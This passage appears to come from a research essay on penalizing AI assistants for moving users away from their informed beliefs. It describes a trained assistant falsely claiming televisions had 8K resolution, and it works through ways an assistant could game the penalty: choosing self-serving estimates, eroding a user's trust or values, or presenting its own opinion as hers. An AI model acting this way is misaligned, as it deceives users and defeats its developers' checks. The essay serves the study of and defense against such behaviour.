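People rated the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a judge who knows the consequences is a useful, if partial, substitute for one who has studied the evidence. The method suits questions whose answers eventually become clear, such as whether a television plays 3D films. It is less suited to decisions like moving a parent into a care home, because the person who made the decision may never find out whether it was wrong.

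Judging advice by a single outcome can penalize good advice that turns out badly, as a baseline of truth can. Simulating many outcomes would average out the luck, but only if the simulator's probabilities are accurate.

### Training finds the scorer's mistakes

The model trained on immediate ratings learned to exploit a weakness in its scorer. The scorer was another language model, which couldn't see whether products had the features the assistant described. In one experiment, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to tell customers that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, but false claims earned better ratings, so training made them more frequent.

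An estimator of the informed baseline would be in much the same position as that judge. If some way of talking to users lowers the estimated penalty without bringing them closer to their informed beliefs, training will tend to reinforce it, whether or not the assistant has intentions. At least three kinds of behavior could lower the estimate in this way.

### Picking a convenient estimate

In the supplement example, the user's informed credence could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on how she learned about the two trials. Suppose the assistant estimates this credence itself and earns a commission worth 0.10 if she buys the supplement. She will buy it if her credence that it helps is above 0.4. The assistant's score is the commission minus the divergence D(q ‖ p), where q is the estimate and p is her credence after the conversation.

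| What the assistant tells her | Her credence | Score if the estimate is 0.33 | Score if the estimate is 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials, side by side | 0.33 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Both trials, favorable first | 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Only the favorable trial | 0.80 | −0.41 | −0.02 |

With an estimate of 0.33, the assistant scores best by presenting the trials side by side, and the user doesn't buy, but with an estimate of 0.59, it scores best by describing the favorable trial first, and she buys. An auditor who saw only this conversation would struggle to call 0.59 unreasonable, because the user might hold that belief after reading about both trials. Even with the higher estimate, hiding the unfavorable trial scores worse than presenting it second.

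An assistant could get a similar result by choosing how to word a question to a separate estimator. For each topic, Pohl and colleagues showed half their participants a statement in favor and the other half a statement against. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted that reading the comments would lower support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement favored it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Real people's support fell by similar amounts, 0.43 and 0.36.

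### Changing the user so that her informed self agrees

Under semi-ideal conditions, a person has information and time, but how she judges the information still depends on what she trusts and values. An assistant that changes what she trusts or values can therefore move the baseline.

Suppose the assistant persuades the supplement user, without good reason, that the scientists behind the unfavorable trial are careless. She now treats their result as counting only 2 to 1 against the supplement instead of 8 to 1. After reading about both trials, she would reach odds of 4 to 2, a credence of 2/3. If the developer estimates her informed belief after the conversation, the assistant can leave her at 2/3 without a penalty. If the developer estimates it before the conversation, it is 1/3, and leaving her at 2/3 incurs a penalty of 0.231.

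Trust in the assistant can have the same effect. Tarsney writes that he relies on navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular billboards, and he expects people to depend on AI assistants for much more. If the informed user counts the assistant's word as evidence, an assistant that has won her trust can raise her informed credence in a claim just by asserting it. A developer can prevent this by excluding the assistant's statements from the evidence, but the informed user may still interpret the remaining evidence in light of what the assistant told her.

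Changes in values are harder to judge. Over several months, an assistant might talk to the woman with the elderly father mostly about her own career and need for rest. Her informed credence that moving him would be wrong could fall from 0.8 to 0.3 without her learning anything new about care homes. She might have come to a wiser view of her own needs, or the assistant might have worn down a commitment she would rather have kept. We can't use her informed self to decide which happened, because that self now has the new values too.

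### Presenting the assistant's opinion as hers

A model asked what a user would believe may give the same answer it would give without knowing anything about the user. Peng and colleagues' twins, which were models given personal information about the people they imitated, differed on a scale from 0 to 1 by an average of 0.175 from the same model without that information and by 0.252 from the people themselves. If the estimator defaults to its own answer in this way and shares a model with the assistant, the assistant can state its own opinion with little penalty, because the estimator predicts that the fully informed user would hold much the same opinion.

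Some of these shared opinions would suit the company that built the model. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they simulated, and rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. Suppose a user is worried about targeted advertising and would still be worried after reading about it. An estimator with this bias would predict that her worry would fade, so an assistant that reassured her would appear to be moving her toward her informed belief.

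This error is easy to miss when the model happens to be right, because its opinion then matches the user's informed belief. To find it, researchers would have to look at questions on which people who have studied the evidence disagree with the model, such as the one about the Korean reactors.

### Taking the estimate away from the assistant

The simplest protection against self-serving estimates is to have a separate system estimate the baseline without seeing the conversation. *RLHS* relies on the same principle. Its simulator may be wrong about how a purchase turns out, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising her hopes.

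For an informed baseline, the estimator would receive the question, the evidence and some facts about the user. If it wrongly predicts 0.59 for the supplement, the assistant will learn to leave users at 0.59, but nothing the assistant tells them can raise the estimate to 0.80. This arrangement keeps the assistant from making the error worse, but it does not correct the error. The assistant could still learn to steer conversations toward subjects where the estimator's errors favor the assistant.

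Using a different company's model as the estimator would help only if the two models didn't share opinions. Jang and colleagues tested six models from several companies, and all six ended up on the same side of the reactor question. The penalty also requires an estimate of what the user believes after the conversation. If a simulated user supplies that estimate, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, training can exploit the simulation's mistakes too.

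The developer could fix the model of the user before the conversation starts, so that the assistant can't move the baseline by changing her trust or values. This would also preserve her real starting position, which Pohl and colleagues found essential. But people often mention important facts partway through a conversation. Suppose a user's informed credence that a painkiller is safe for her is 0.95, until she mentions that she takes a blood thinner. Against the fixed baseline, a warning that lowered her credence to 0.05 would get a penalty of 2.65, while silence, which would leave it at 0.95, would get a penalty of 0.

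The developer could let the estimator add facts that the user states but ignore any change in what she trusts or cares about. But a remark such as "I don't believe drug companies any more" could express a view she has long held or one that the conversation has just produced. Freezing the estimator's model of her for a single conversation would also leave in place any influence from earlier ones, and freezing it permanently would tie the baseline to the values she had on the day she first used the assistant.

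### Checking estimates against people who did the research

A developer could pick questions at random, pay people to study the evidence and compare their conclusions with the assistant's estimates. This would catch a consistent bias that can't be seen in any single conversation. If people's informed credences about the supplement have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average from 25 people has a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect an assistant whose estimates are 0.25 too high. To detect a bias of only 0.02, which could still be profitable across millions of conversations, the developer would need about 625 people.

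Hewitt and colleagues suggest examining large divergences from the deliberative polls one at a time, and would be especially concerned about those that benefit the company behind the model. By the same reasoning, spot checks would start with questions on which the assistant or its owner gains from the error.

The same data could improve the estimates. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues studied, a simple statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same question explained 15% of the variation between individuals, compared with 5% for the language model. Predicting the average answer also worked better than using the language models, so a developer might do better to measure informed opinion once for each common question than to simulate every user. There is no average to use for a question that nobody has studied.

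Fast judgments might replace some of the slow ones. When Evans and colleagues removed the slow judgments from 97% of the cases in their training data, their best algorithm's error on political claims rose only from 0.123 to 0.127. This result probably overstates how well fast judgments can replace slow ones, because the two were so similar in their data.

A developer could also use the checks to correct the penalties during training. If it checked one in 1,000 conversations at random and multiplied each correction by 1,000, the penalties would be right on average, but a few very large corrections could make training erratic.

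### Separate defensive systems

Tarsney's defensive systems, which would add missing context to what an assistant says, could also test models before release. He suggests training a defensive system by reinforcing statements whose effects on people match the results of sustained inquiry. He thinks the expense might be manageable because developers would have to do this only about once for each generation of AI systems.

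Unlike a penalty, a defensive system can give the user the missing evidence without predicting what she will conclude from it. In the supplement case, it would add the unfavorable trial and leave her to weigh it. But if developers train it as Tarsney suggests, its reward also depends on knowing what people would conclude. It could then learn the same mistakes as the estimator, particularly if both come from the same base model.

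Tarsney argues that defensive systems could keep up with more capable assistants because people are generally easier to lead toward the beliefs they would reach on reflection than away from them. A defensive system can often just present the evidence, while a deceiver has to work against the evidence and keep its story consistent. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found no evidence of such an advantage for true answers. Tarsney also says that the advantage isn't absolute and that a dangerous system might need to deceive people only once or twice.

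He would therefore give the defensive system artificial advantages. It would have full information about the assistant, while the assistant would know as little as possible about it. Before release, it could run thousands of simulated conversations, for instance posing as a gullible official, to see whether the assistant takes advantage. This test doesn't require an exact baseline, because if the assistant tells a gullible official something different from what it tells a careful one, that difference shows it is exploiting gullibility.

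### Asking about a day of research

Under the 2021 proposal, called truthfulness amplification, users ask an assistant whether a day of research would change their minds. They could also ask whether an impartial auditor would judge its last statement misleading. This requires no new system. Tarsney objects that people can't question an advertisement, that an unwary user may not think of the right question, and that a capable system could discourage her from asking by building unwarranted trust.

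The technique also assumes that the assistant avoids falsehoods it should have recognized. But answering the question requires predicting one person's considered opinion, which language models do poorly, so an assistant could wrongly answer "no" and have a good excuse for not recognizing the error. If it had already taught the user to distrust opposing evidence, "no" might even be true, because a day of reading would no longer change her mind.

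A developer could deal with the first two of Tarsney's objections by asking the question on the user's behalf after every statement. Requiring a probability would make the answers testable. If an assistant gives a 10% chance that a day's research would change a user's mind, about 20 of every 200 such users who do the research should change their minds. If 60 do, the assistant has been overstating how well its claims would hold up. Each test would take 200 person-days, so a developer might run a few before releasing a model but couldn't use them to score every conversation in training.
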